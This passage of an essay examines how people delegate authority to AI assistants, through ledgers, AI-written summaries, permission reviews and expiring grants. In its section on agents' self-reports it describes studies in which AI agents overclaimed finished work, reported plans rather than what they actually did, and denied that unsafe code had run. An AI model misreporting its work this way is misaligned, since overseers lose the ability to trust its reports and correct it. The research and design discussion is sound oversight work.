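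A fairly simple experiment could find out. Researchers could give a ledger to a random half of a group of new users. After six months, they should count how many grants each half had narrowed or withdrawn, and test how accurately people in each half could describe what their assistant was able to do. The second measure matters because someone who understands how much they have delegated and is happy with it has no reason to withdraw anything.

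Some benefits don't depend on Dana reading the ledger. Software could use it to block a dangerous combination of grants, and after a disputed payment, she and her bank could check what the assistant was allowed to do. The record may help the bank more than her, though, since entry 16 is good evidence that she allowed payments under $50.

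## AI-written summaries of what has been handed over

Few people would read all 264 pieces of information in Dana's ledger, but many might read half a page a month. An AI could write that half page from the ledger and a log of its own actions. The summary would explain in plain language what the AI is allowed to decide, what it has decided and what has changed since the last summary.

Part of Dana's November summary might look like this:

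| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What the assistant may decide | "It can pay any bill under $50. There is no limit on the number of bills." |
| What it decided | "In November it paid six bills, $212 in all." |
| What has changed | "Since 3 November it can also book travel, with no price limit." |

The sentences in a summary about what the assistant may decide matter most for consent, because they include authority it hasn't used yet. A notice that only counts how often the assistant used each permission would leave out that unused authority.

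### How software produces a summary

The software selects entries from the ledger and actions from the log, groups them, ranks the groups and writes the summary. One AI model may do all this in a single pass, but each step can introduce a different kind of mistake.

Selection can leave out a grant, and no later step will restore it. Grouping can hide a limit or a risk. If the summary combines groceries and bills as "household spending", Dana may not notice that the assistant can pay bills of up to $50 each with no monthly limit. If it lists email and bills separately, she may not notice that the assistant can file away the receipts for its own payments.

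Ranking needs a rule about what matters. If the software ranks by frequency, email sorting comes first, although much less depends on it than on groceries or bills. An AI model's own judgments of importance aren't dependable either. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two leading models grade the importance of details from medical consultations. Their agreement was only 0.177, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models given written grading rules reached 0.662, although they were a different pair and graded more details.

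When an AI writes the summary, it can write a sentence that is false, or one that is true but too broad. For example, it can easily turn "pays bills under $50" into "takes care of your bills".

### Testing whether a summary is faithful

A faithful summary contains only true statements, leaves out nothing important, and gives each matter roughly the weight its stakes deserve. A summary whose statements are all true can still omit important matters and give others far too much or too little weight.

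Suppose an AI writes two versions of Dana's summary. The short version leaves out groceries and bills. The email-heavy version mentions all six main grants, but half its words are about email sorting. The table compares them using the earlier rough measure of authority, on which the six grants total 800.

| Grant | Authority | Share of authority | Short version | Share of words in email-heavy version |
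|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming email | 60 | 7.5% | Mentioned | 50% |
| Send routine replies | 160 | 20% | Mentioned | 20% |
| Reschedule meetings | 100 | 12.5% | Mentioned | 10% |
| Reorder groceries | 240 | 30% | Left out | 5% |
| Pay bills under $50 | 180 | 22.5% | Left out | 5% |
| Book travel | 60 | 7.5% | Mentioned | 10% |

The short version names four of the six grants (67%), but those four account for only 380 of the 800 units of authority Dana has handed over (47.5%). Every sentence in it is true, so someone who checked it line by line would find nothing wrong.

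The email-heavy version covers all 800 units, but email sorting's share of the words is 42.5 percentage points higher than its share of authority, and travel's is 2.5 points higher. About 45% of the words would have to move to other grants for the shares to match. They needn't match exactly, because some small grants take longer to explain, but Dana would probably come away thinking that the assistant mainly tidies her inbox.

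Both scores depend on the guesses behind the 800. They also don't account for how grants combine, so a summary could score perfectly without mentioning that the assistant controls the evidence of its own payments. A sensible test would require the summary to include each dangerous pair of grants.

### False and overstated claims

Most of the evidence on AI summaries concerns science, news and medicine, not the permissions people have given. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the originals, such as a finding about some patients restated as a claim about patients in general, or a result restated as a recommendation. Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26%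 to 73% of cases. For medical articles that experts had also summarised, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

Asking ChatGPT-4o for accuracy seemed to make its summaries overgeneralize more. With a simple prompt, its summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained 45 more broad conclusions than the abstracts themselves. When the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies, the difference rose to 60. A setting that makes a model's output less random reduced the odds of broad conclusions by about three quarters, and the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so the problem is not inevitable.

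Peters and Chin-Yee also counted changes from past to present tense. These are often harmless in a science summary but less so in a summary of permissions, where "paid six bills under $50" and "pays your bills" describe quite different amounts of authority.

For the European Broadcasting Union and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication with similar results.

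These assistants had to find their own sources, whereas Dana's would work from a ledger. They also had the fewest problems with simple, stable facts. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A $50 ceiling is more like the World Cup question, which is a reason to expect better results from a summary of permissions.

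Results have also improved in some areas. The BBC's own share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between its first study and this one, which tested the free versions available in mid-2025. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), reviewers found no invented or distorted claims in 75 answers each from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about research on microbes and cancer. However, the larger models left out more than the smaller ones. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the newer models in their study tended to overgeneralise more than the older ones. Newer models may well write fewer false sentences about Dana's permissions, but it isn't safe to assume that they will leave less out.

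### What goes missing

Omissions matter a great deal in medicine, where AI now drafts many records of consultations. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of errors in such notes. In *OmitEHR*, Lin (2026) also describes omission as the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records.

An omission is hard to catch because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, it leaves no text to verify. Fox and colleagues tested this with pairs of medical notes that differed by one error. AI checkers scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%.

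In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to machines. But doctors know what a medical note should contain. To notice that a summary has left out the grocery permission, Dana would have to remember granting it in June.

### What agents report about their own work

Research on coding agents gives some idea of how well an assistant summarises its own decisions and actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

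Few readers would want a report that lists all 59 actions, so this figure isn't damning by itself. It is more worrying that when an agent departed from its plan, the order of events in its report tended to be closer to the plan than to what it had actually done. If Dana's assistant planned to move one meeting but moved three, a report that resembled the plan could mislead her when she most needed an accurate account.

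Some reports also claimed results without the work that would establish them. One stated that all tests had passed when the agent had run none. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't reliably estimate how common this was, because the AI they used to check claims accepted them too readily. In a sample of 99 claims that were hard to match to the log, it accepted 67%, while a human reader accepted 36%.

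Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false reports more directly. In 1,140 trials, they asked agents built on twelve recent models to review sets of files small enough for the models to handle. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 trials (67.9%). The agent's report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, claiming a complete review in 409 and not mentioning the gap in 213. In the other 152, the agent admitted that it hadn't read everything.

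The false claims also concealed real failures. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. More capable models weren't noticeably more honest about incomplete work. But Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, and they made the tasks demanding because easier ones didn't reliably produce the problem. An assistant that reports on six bill payments has much less reason to skip work.

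Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a far lower rate in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They examined 23,247 code changes that agents had proposed to software projects and judged that 1.7% had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. The most common fault was describing changes the agent hadn't made. The true rate is probably higher, because their automatic method found only about 55% of the mismatches that human readers found in a test sample. They also compared descriptions with the finished code rather than with everything the agent had done. Project maintainers accepted 28% of the badly described changes, compared with 80% of the others, perhaps partly because they could see the code. Dana would see only the summary unless she opened the log.

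It matters particularly when a summary leaves out a security problem. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted unsafe code under a name that a program would load by mistake. The planted code ran in 62 trials. The agents showed awareness of the risk at some point in 46 of these trials but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports. In three of those 13 reports, the agents denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had.

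### The delegate's conflict of interest

Companies don't let treasurers audit their own accounts, because people whose work is under review shouldn't control the evidence. An assistant that writes Dana's summary of what she has handed over to it is in a similar position, since the summary will affect how much authority she leaves it.

This problem can arise even if the AI doesn't want power. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, because an evaluator who sees only the final answer can't tell finished work from a convincing claim to have finished it, and may even give a lower rating to an honest admission of a gap. They haven't tested whether this causes the false reports, but OpenAI blamed such evaluators for false claims by an earlier model, o3. It responded by training o3 on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6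 models in the study were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

The assistant's maker has an interest too, if it earns more when people delegate more. It could instruct the assistant to open every summary with "You saved eleven hours this month" and mention the missing bill limit last. Both statements might be true, but presenting them in that order would encourage Dana to keep everything as it is.

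### Checking the summary

The most dependable safeguard is to take selection and ranking away from the AI. Ordinary software can apply fixed rules to the ledger, such as listing every active grant in order of authority and always stating when a limit is missing. It can also insert the amounts and dates, so that the AI writes only the connecting sentences. The summary would be dull, but it couldn't leave out groceries because a model rated them unimportant. It would still miss any grant that the ledger missed, and somebody would have to choose the rules, preferably not the assistant's maker alone.

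A second AI model could check the result. Fox and colleagues found that asking a model whether anything is missing works badly. Having it list the facts and then look for each one works better. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the medical notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another flagged 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both still missed most of the faulty notes. Dana's case should be easier because her ledger already lists the facts. The checker would only have to answer narrow questions, such as whether the summary states that bills have no monthly limit.

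Checkers have other weaknesses. Both versions struggled when a missing fact was also mentioned elsewhere in the note. A checker might pass a summary that lists November's bill payments but never explains the permission behind them. According to *Sci2Pol* (2025), leading models often label overstated claims as fully supported. A checker from the same maker as the assistant may also miss the same errors the assistant does or judge its work too leniently.

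*COVERAGE-TRACE* proposes a different check, which tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact. Software could change Dana's ceiling from $50 to $500 in a copy of the ledger, then measure how likely a model is to produce the same summary from the original and from the altered copy. If the two likelihoods are about equal, the summary probably doesn't convey the ceiling.

Each sentence of Dana's summary could also link to the ledger entry or action behind it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking a claim about a result to the action that verified it, and marking claims that no action verified. "Your flight is confirmed", for instance, should link to the airline's confirmation, not just to the assistant's request. But Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to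 links. Links also can't reveal a grant that the summary omits. To catch omissions, the software would have to list every ledger entry that no sentence mentions.

Finally, Dana could do a small audit herself. The ledger software would pick a few entries at random, and she would check whether the summary describes them fairly. If the summary had left out two of her six main grants, checking two of the six at random would reveal an omission 60% of the time, and checking three would do so 80% of the time. For this to work, she has to start from the ledger, and the assistant mustn't choose the entries.

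### Whether reading a summary ratifies the total

In the law of agency, a principal can *ratify*, or approve afterwards, an act that an agent had no authority to perform. Ratification generally doesn't bind a principal who didn't know the important facts. By the same standard, if Dana replied "looks good" to the short summary, she wouldn't be ratifying what her assistant does with groceries and bills.

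Reading a faithful summary gives a user the information she needs to consent, but she must still decide whether to. People read plenty of things they don't agree with, and a user who understands exactly what an assistant may do might be planning to cancel it.

The summary should also include separate questions about the past and the future. Dana may be happy with the six bills the assistant paid in November and still not want it to pay an unlimited number in December. If the summary only lists the grants one by one, approving it adds little to her 24 separate agreements. It has to describe the total in terms she would recognise, for example that the assistant can rearrange her week and spend her money without asking. If she then says yes, she has consented to the total about as clearly as anyone could expect, at least from that day on.

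A summary may make people feel informed without helping them much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which an interface designed to help people find errors in an agent's work raised their confidence more than their accuracy. The assistant's maker could test for this by asking users a few questions after they read the summary, such as whether the assistant can spend more than $200 on bills in a month.

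Most people probably won't reply to the summaries. Banks commonly set customers a deadline for reporting mistakes on a statement, and AI makers could do the same for summaries. But a customer who misses the deadline may only have lost the right to complain, without agreeing to anything.

Silence is stronger evidence of approval when more people read the summary. Suppose 80% of users would approve of their arrangement if they understood it and 20% would object, and that everyone who reads the summary and objects says so. If only 15% read it, 3% of all users complain and 97% stay silent. About 82% of the silent users (80 in 97) would approve. The maker already expected 80%, so it has learned almost nothing. If 90% read the summary, about 98% of the silent users would approve, and silence would be fairly good evidence of approval.

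Planting mistakes in the summaries could also help, since the number of people who report them gives a rough idea of how many read the summary. Until there is such an estimate, the ledger should record "summary sent, no reply" rather than "approved".

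## Permission reviews and automatic revocation: lessons from mobile apps

A summary can show Dana a permission she no longer wants, but the permission stays in force until withdrawn. She could withdraw it in a *permission review*, in which a principal looks over existing grants and keeps, narrows or withdraws them. Software could also withdraw some grants for her. Phone makers have tried both because phones are prone to *permission creep*, the build-up of permissions that people no longer need but never withdrew. The Android Open Source Project, which publishes the code behind Google's phone software, estimates that the average user installs more than 50 apps and leaves many unused for long periods.

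### From lists to automatic resets

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions once, when the user installed it. The user had to accept the whole list or do without the app. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. In the laboratory study, 42% didn't know that permissions existed.

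The lists were also longer than necessary. Researchers analysed 940 Android apps in 2011 and found that about a third requested more permissions than they used, sometimes because poor documentation had misled well-meaning developers. Even a careful reader had to accept unneeded permissions to install one of these apps.

In 2015 Android 6.0 moved permission requests to the moment when an app first needs the permission. Users could now refuse one permission and keep the app, and a request for the camera makes more sense to someone who has just tapped a camera button. In a study of 1,719 Android users, Cao and colleagues found that people were more likely to deny requests they didn't expect and less likely to deny requests that came with an explanation (described in Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024, *I do (not) need that Feature!*). People still accept most requests.

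An answer given at first use also covers later uses, which may be quite different. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, modified Android to record when apps accessed protected data, and tried it with 36 people. At least 80% of them would have liked to block at least one request, and they considered more than a third of the requests invasive. The study came out before Android 6.0 introduced prompts at first use, but those prompts don't solve this problem, because someone who lets an app use their location to find a restaurant may not want it to check where they are at midnight.

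Android 11 introduced one-time permissions for location, the camera and the microphone. These permissions don't accumulate, because they end as soon as the app moves into the background. They work like the one-off approvals that AI agents ask for, and they have the same drawback of prompting the user again next time.

In a 2015 field study, *Your Location Has Been Shared 5,398 Times!*, Almuhimedi and colleagues found that notices counting how often apps had accessed people's location led them to restrict permissions. Such counts may be less effective for AI agents. A count of 5,398 is startling because few people expect an app to check their location that often, but Dana would probably take "sorted 600 emails" as a sign of good service.

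Android 12 added a Privacy Dashboard that shows which apps have access to which sensors and lets the user change that access. Like the notices, it helps only people who look at it and then act. Automatic reset, which Google introduced with Android 11, requires no action from the user.

### How Android's automatic reset works

The reset depends on how long an app has gone unused, so Android first needs a definition of use. Android Developers' *App hibernation*, part of Google's documentation, gives these examples:

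| Event | Does it count as use? |
|---|---|
| The user opens the app | Yes |
| The user interacts with its widget or taps its notification | Yes, on Android 11 and later |
| The user dismisses its notification | No |
| Another app or the operating system calls on part of it, as with a password manager | Yes |
| The app runs a scheduled job or sets an alarm | No |

If nothing in the "yes" rows happens for "a few months", Android resets the app's permissions. A Google spokesperson confirmed to The Register (2021) that the company had left the period vague so that nobody could game the system. An app that knew the deadline could, for example, send a tempting notification the day before. But developers can read the exact period from their own phones. In a blog post called *Android 12*, one phone owner reports a setting of 7,776,000,000 milliseconds, which is 90 days.

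The reset applies to the permissions that apps request through a prompt. It has the same effect as the user changing each one to "Deny" in the settings. If both the app and the phone use Android 12 or later, the app also goes into *hibernation*. It can no longer run jobs in the background or receive push notifications, and Android deletes its temporary files. The user gets a notification and can reopen the app or delete it. Reopening it ends the hibernation but doesn't restore the permissions, so the app has to ask for them again.

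Several kinds of app are exempt from automatic revocation, including apps in a work profile, apps that control the device for an employer, and apps that a phone company needs for its service. An app can also ask its user for an exemption, which Google suggests for apps that people expect to work unattended, such as those that report family members' locations or sync a smartwatch with the phone.

Visontay and Jiang (2021), in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, announced that Google would extend the feature to phones running Android 6.0 to 10 with Google Play services, starting in December 2021. Google later moved the start to January 2022, according to XDA Developers' *Google will expand the permission auto-reset feature to Android 6.0+ devices* (2021). The reset is on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later. Users have to turn it on themselves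 for apps built for earlier versions. An app whose developer abandoned it years ago therefore keeps its permissions unless the user acts, even though people are especially likely to have forgotten it.

### What people do with their permissions

Prange and colleagues also ran the most detailed of these field studies. In spring 2022 they recruited 132 Android users, mostly young Europeans, and checked the permissions on their phones every two hours for two weeks. At the start, the average participant had about 99 apps and had granted 304 permissions. Reviewing them all at ten seconds each would take about 50 minutes.

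The researchers asked participants whether specific apps had certain permissions. When the app did have the permission, participants got it right 49% of the time. In 21% of cases they wrongly believed that it didn't, and in the rest they didn't know. Someone who doesn't know about a permission has no reason to look for it.

Most of them (125 of 132) did know that they could withdraw permissions, and 92 said they had done so before. Other groups seem less confident. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), a study of app users and developers, reports that 57.9% of users had no idea how to remove a permission. According to *A Participatory Approach for Enhancing Privacy in Wearable Activity Tracker Third-Party Apps* (2024), many owners of fitness trackers leave other companies' access in place because they forgot granting it or didn't know they could revoke it, and those companies can go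 on requesting their data.

During the two weeks, Prange and colleagues recorded 1,802 permission withdrawals, nearly 14 per participant, so people don't just leave everything as it is. Participants gave reasons for 682 of them. They didn't need the feature in about half of these cases, were concerned about privacy in 31%, and hadn't thought about it in about 20%. The total may be unusually high because participants knew the study was about permissions and answered questions about them most days.

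People rarely withdrew permissions from the apps they used most. When they did, the permission was usually one they could do without. For instance, some withdrew camera access from TikTok, which they could still use to watch other people's videos.

After a week, the researchers also asked participants to visit Android's permission settings, which was close to a reminder to review them. The number of changes participants made did not differ significantly between the first and second weeks. This suggests that sending people to a settings page isn't enough, but it is only weak evidence against reminders, since the daily questions had already drawn attention to permissions in the first week.

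### Does automatic reset help?

There is much less evidence about automatic reset. In 2023, *Stuck in the Permissions With You* described it as promising, but its researchers knew of no studies specifically on helping users find and remove unused permissions. None of the users or developers in their study mentioned Android's automatic checks. iPhones had no equivalent at the time.

The best available figures come from the 66 people in Prange and colleagues' study whose phones ran Android 11 or later. Of their 808 permission withdrawals, 32 (4%) involved apps they hadn't used during the two weeks. Even if all 32 were automatic, Android removed only about one permission per person per month, from people who had granted around 300. The true number may be higher, because the researchers' scans skipped apps with no recorded usage time, which are the most likely to lose permissions.

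Automatically removing one permission a month is still useful, because nobody would probably ever remove a forgotten app's permissions by hand. To judge whether Android removes the right permissions, Google could count how often people grant them again after a reset. If they seldom do, few people miss those permissions. The count would be harder to interpret if people had stopped reading the prompts, since they might grant a permission again without wanting to.

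### Why disuse is a poor guide for AI agents

Android measures disuse by app, so a video app that someone opens every day can keep a camera permission it hasn't used for years. The same rule would not help Dana, who has one assistant and uses it daily. Software would have to track when each grant was last used.

Suppose it did, and 8 of her 24 grants, such as the one for renewing library loans, had been idle for three months. Withdrawing them would cut the number of pairs of grants that might interact from 276 to 120. An attacker who took over the assistant would also have fewer permissions to use. Dana would hardly notice the loss, so this kind of clean-up is well worth having.

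But Dana's rough total of $800 a month would stay the same, because the assistant makes no decisions under a permission it doesn't use. Disuse is good evidence that she no longer needs a permission, but regular use is evidence only that the assistant needs it for something, not that she would still approve of how much the assistant does.

For grants in regular use, the date when Dana last looked at what the assistant did with them would be more informative. Android's rules already partly reflect this idea, because a scheduled job doesn't count as use. But withdrawing every grant that an agent used unattended would remove most of the useful ones. Dana wants her bills paid without having to think about them, just as some parents want an app to report where their children are. A phone can exempt a few such apps, but an assistant would need exemptions for nearly everything it does. A long period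 without attention is therefore a better reason to ask Dana about a grant than to withdraw it.

Android's rule that a call from another app counts as use would work badly for AI agents. It makes sense for a password manager, which people use mainly through other software. But if Dana's assistant and an AI travel agent kept calling each other, each could prevent the other's permissions from being revoked for years without her opening either of them.

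Revoking an AI assistant's permission by mistake can also do more harm than revoking a mobile app's. A camera app that loses a permission can request it again when the user next opens the app, but Dana might not find out that her assistant had stopped paying bills until she was charged a late fee.

### Taking permissions back from AI agents

An AI assistant is more like an app linked to an online account than an app on a phone, in that it works through services such as email and calendars. According to Prange and colleagues, Balash and colleagues studied apps linked to Google accounts and found that people worried about giving these apps personal information, but worried less about giving them access to email, calendars and cloud storage. An assistant depends heavily on that access, so if people revoke mainly the permissions that worry them, a review may leave its most useful powers untouched.

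Even a user who wants to withdraw a permission may not be able to. Of the 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission. Two of those six allow changes only between sessions, so a user couldn't withdraw anything during a long task. Many of the researchers who designed the systems concentrated on other goals, such as making permissions easy to set, defining them precisely and enforcing them reliably. They may have left out a settings page because any competent company could add one, but adding one takes some thought, because somebody has to decide what happens to a half-finished task when it loses its permission.

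Commercial agents did better, with most of the five that Michael and Roesner tested letting users change permissions later. Besides checking the menus, the researchers withdrew a permission and asked the agent to repeat the task to see whether it failed.

This is how they found that old Claude Cowork sessions kept their access to a folder. As far as they could tell, the only permanent ways to end that access were to use the operating system's own controls, where it had any, or to uninstall the app. They found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser. The agent could open Gmail in that browser without the permission ChatGPT needed elsewhere. A user who withdrew email access in one part of the product could therefore have left it available in another.

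These products change quickly, and the companies may have fixed some of the faults. Michael and Roesner also mention a survey of 18 web agents in which Zhang and Wang found deceptive or missing revocation options, so the problem isn't limited to two companies.

Withdrawing a permission on Android is more dependable partly because the operating system controls the camera, and an app can't overrule it. An AI agent's permissions are often settings in the agent's own app and access that other services have granted. Dana can be sure she has withdrawn a permission only if whatever controls the resource, such as her bank, stops accepting the assistant's requests.

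### The consent burden

A more basic problem is that reviews give the user more work. Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, argues that consent shifts a burden from companies to individuals, which she calls the *consent burden*. People have to collect and process the information and make the decisions, and they may be liable if things go badly. She argues that companies and regulators present this as giving people control, but that it often leaves them with little control or recourse.

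A monthly permission review could give Dana more responsibility for what her AI assistant does without giving her more control over it. If she spent one minute a month on each of her 24 permissions, she would spend nearly five hours a year supervising a product she uses to save time. If the assistant then wasted her money, its maker could point out that she had reviewed the permission twelve times and kept it.

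Being in charge requires some of this work, and many people would gladly spend a few minutes a year on it. Abolishing reviews would also leave the original grants in force, which is hardly better for Dana. Corren proposes that regulators count the consent burden when they design rules, much as they routinely count the regulatory burden on companies. A regulator that wanted AI makers to offer reviews could first ask how many minutes a typical user would need, and what happens to users who never do one.

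Revoking permissions by default is one way to reduce the burden of reviewing them. With Android's automatic reset, the user doesn't have to find a forgotten app, remember what it can do or decide whether to trust it. To get a permission back, the app has to ask for it. This default also needs less justification than one that gives an AI more authority without asking, because Dana can restore a permission more easily than she can undo what an assistant did with it.

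Permissions in daily use need a gentler default than withdrawal. If Dana ignored repeated questions about her bills, the assistant could keep paying the companies it had paid before but ask her about any new one. Her electricity would stay on, and the assistant would have somewhat less authority. Software can also make a permission expire on a fixed date, no matter how often the assistant uses it.

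Reviews triggered by a change would also save work, because Dana would have to consider only the grants the change affects. If the assistant usually pays six bills a month and suddenly pays fifteen, the software could show her that one permission, the two figures and the new payees. She would then have a reason to look and something specific to judge, which a monthly list of 24 familiar entries wouldn't give her.

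Another good time for a review is when Dana changes a permission herself. Prange and colleagues found that when participants changed an app's permissions, they changed more than one about seven times out of ten. Some of these bursts probably came from setting up new apps, but the researchers suggest that they could also be moments when people are willing to deal with privacy. If Dana stops the assistant from ordering groceries because it bought the wrong things three times, she might well spend another minute considering whether it should still pay her bills.

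## Expiring grants and sunset clauses

Dana's ledger entry for bill payments has "None" in the expiry field, so the assistant can keep paying her bills for years if she does nothing. An *expiring grant* instead lapses at a set time unless the principal renews it. If Dana had granted the permission on 14 August for three months, it would have lapsed on 14 November, however often the assistant had used it. The assistant's maker wouldn't have to guess whether Dana's silence meant approval, because the permission would end if she said nothing.

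Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in whether they lapse or continue when the legislature does nothing, since it can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one. This default matters because overriding it takes work, and blocking a repeal is almost always easier than passing a new law. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Dana has to remember a standing grant, find the setting and switch it off to end it, whereas the assistant has to ask her to renew an expiring one.

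Gersen argues that temporary laws have the advantage over permanent ones when the first decision is likely to be wrong. When Dana first lets the assistant pay bills, she has never seen it pay one, so an end date makes sense.

### Leases, tokens and single tasks

Computer systems have long used permissions that expire. Under a *lease*, a program may use a resource for a fixed time and must renew the lease to keep using it. Home routers commonly lend network addresses to laptops this way, so they can reuse an address after a visitor leaves. The tokens that agents use to access online services can also expire, often within an hour, as can *certificates*, which are signed statements of who holds a digital key.

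A service can enforce an expiry just by checking the date on a token or certificate. If Dana revokes a permission and the message never reaches her bank, a one-hour token still stops working within the hour.

But short-lived tokens mainly limit what a thief can do with a stolen one. Many services also give the agent a longer-lasting token that it can exchange for new hourly ones without asking the user. Dana's assistant could renew its access over 2,000 times in three months without notifying her. Her consent expires only if the longer-lasting token also expires.

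A grant can also end when the agent finishes a task. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an article by a designer of AI products for companies, gives the example of an employee who wants to see a customer's data. Once she confirms, the agent may submit one request for one kind of access, and this authority expires if the agent doesn't use it. If the reply gets lost, the agent can safely retry, because the system recognises the request and doesn't create a second one. The agent needs a new confirmation to ask for any other data.

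Like other one-off approvals, such grants suit occasional jobs better than daily ones. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*, a technology executive describes people who grant permissions to solve one problem and then forget to revoke them. He expects banks and other providers will have to build in automatic timeouts, since users can't be relied on to revoke permissions themselves.

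### When a grant lapses halfway through a task

Suppose Dana has allowed the assistant to book her travel until midnight, and by then it has bought her flight out but not her flight home. Stopping there would be worse than either finishing the booking or never starting it.

Congress limited the American Bankruptcy Act of 1800 to about five years but let officials finish any case they had opened before it expired. Dana's assistant could likewise finish booking a trip it had begun to arrange, but not start on another.

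The exception has to be narrow. Unlike a trip, "looking after my bills" has no end, so an assistant that counted it as work in progress would never lose the permission. It would be safer to give unfinished tasks their own deadline, perhaps a week, and a limit on further spending. The software could also check the expiry date before starting something it can't easily leave half done.

### How many grants stay in force

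If Dana makes grants at a steady rate, the number in force eventually settles at

grants in force = new grants per month × average lifetime in months

If she makes two new grants a month, each lasting three months, and renews none, only those from the last three months are in force, so there are 6. Without expiry, she would have 24 after one year and 48 after two.

Renewals lengthen the average lifetime. Every grant lasts for its first three months. If Dana renews a share r of the grants that come up, that share lasts for a second term, r² for a third, and so on, so the average lifetime is

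3 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 3/(1 − r) months

| Share renewed each time | Average lifetime | Grants in force in the long run | Renewal decisions per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 months | 6 | 2 |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 | 4 |
| 80% | 15 months | 30 | 10 |
| 97% | 100 months | 200 | 67 |

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Nobody knows whether people would renew grants as readily, but if Dana renewed 97% of hers, expiry would do very little to limit their number. She would have about 23 grants after a year instead of 24. The total would keep rising for decades, passing 180 after nearly 19 years, when she would be answering about 60 renewal requests a month.

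The formula unrealistically assumes that every grant is equally likely to be renewed. Suppose Dana always renews one of the two grants she makes each month and never renews the other. She renews half of them the first time they come up, as in the second row, but after ten years she has 123 in force instead of 12. These may well be the 123 she finds useful. Like withdrawing unused permissions, expiry would then remove the ones she doesn't want without limiting how much the assistant controls. To find out whether expiry limits the total, a company would have to track how long grants last, because the first renewal rate can be misleading.

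### The American sunset laws

An end date in a law is called a *sunset clause*. An early version of the idea appears in the U.S. Constitution, which allows Congress to fund an army for no more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that this limit would force legislators to reconsider the army and give their opponents regular chances to alert the public. Gersen adds, as Hamilton did not, that a temporary law may be easier to pass and that legislators may examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal.

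The largest trial of the idea began in Colorado in 1976. Under the new *sunset laws*, state agencies would close on set dates unless the legislature voted to keep them. Stephens (1982), in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, reported that 35 states had such laws and had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies. Legislatures closed almost one in five of them. Stephens wrote the report for Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the laws.

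*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) found a similar share in more recent reviews. Of 505 reviews in 11 states, 104 (21%) ended with the board or law being eliminated. But Ohio accounted for 79 of the 104, because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states, the share was about 11%, and four of them eliminated nothing.

Most of the agencies may have deserved to survive, so a high survival rate doesn't prove that the reviews were a formality. Some reviews also led to changes short of closure. Maryland, for instance, abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, and gave the work to a committee under the state's nursing board. In a sample of 15 reports that Baugus and Bose describe as unscientific, seven agencies or laws survived with significant changes or recommendations, and five survived without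 them. For Dana, too, a renewal that adds a monthly spending limit may be more useful than a refusal.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, guessed that sunset clauses removed only trivial regulations that legislatures would have repealed anyway, which gives sceptics a reasonable reply.

The reviews also took a median of 500 hours of staff time in Stephens's survey, and half the states complained that they took too long. Alabama's legislature seems to have scheduled so many agencies that it couldn't seriously review even a small share of them. According to the Center for Effective Government, South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they brought in. The Center also cites a survey in which half of the 32 states that had ever had a sunset process had dropped it. Baugus and Bose cite a more favourable estimate, that Texas saved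 $27 for every dollar it spent on reviews, but also a study that found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

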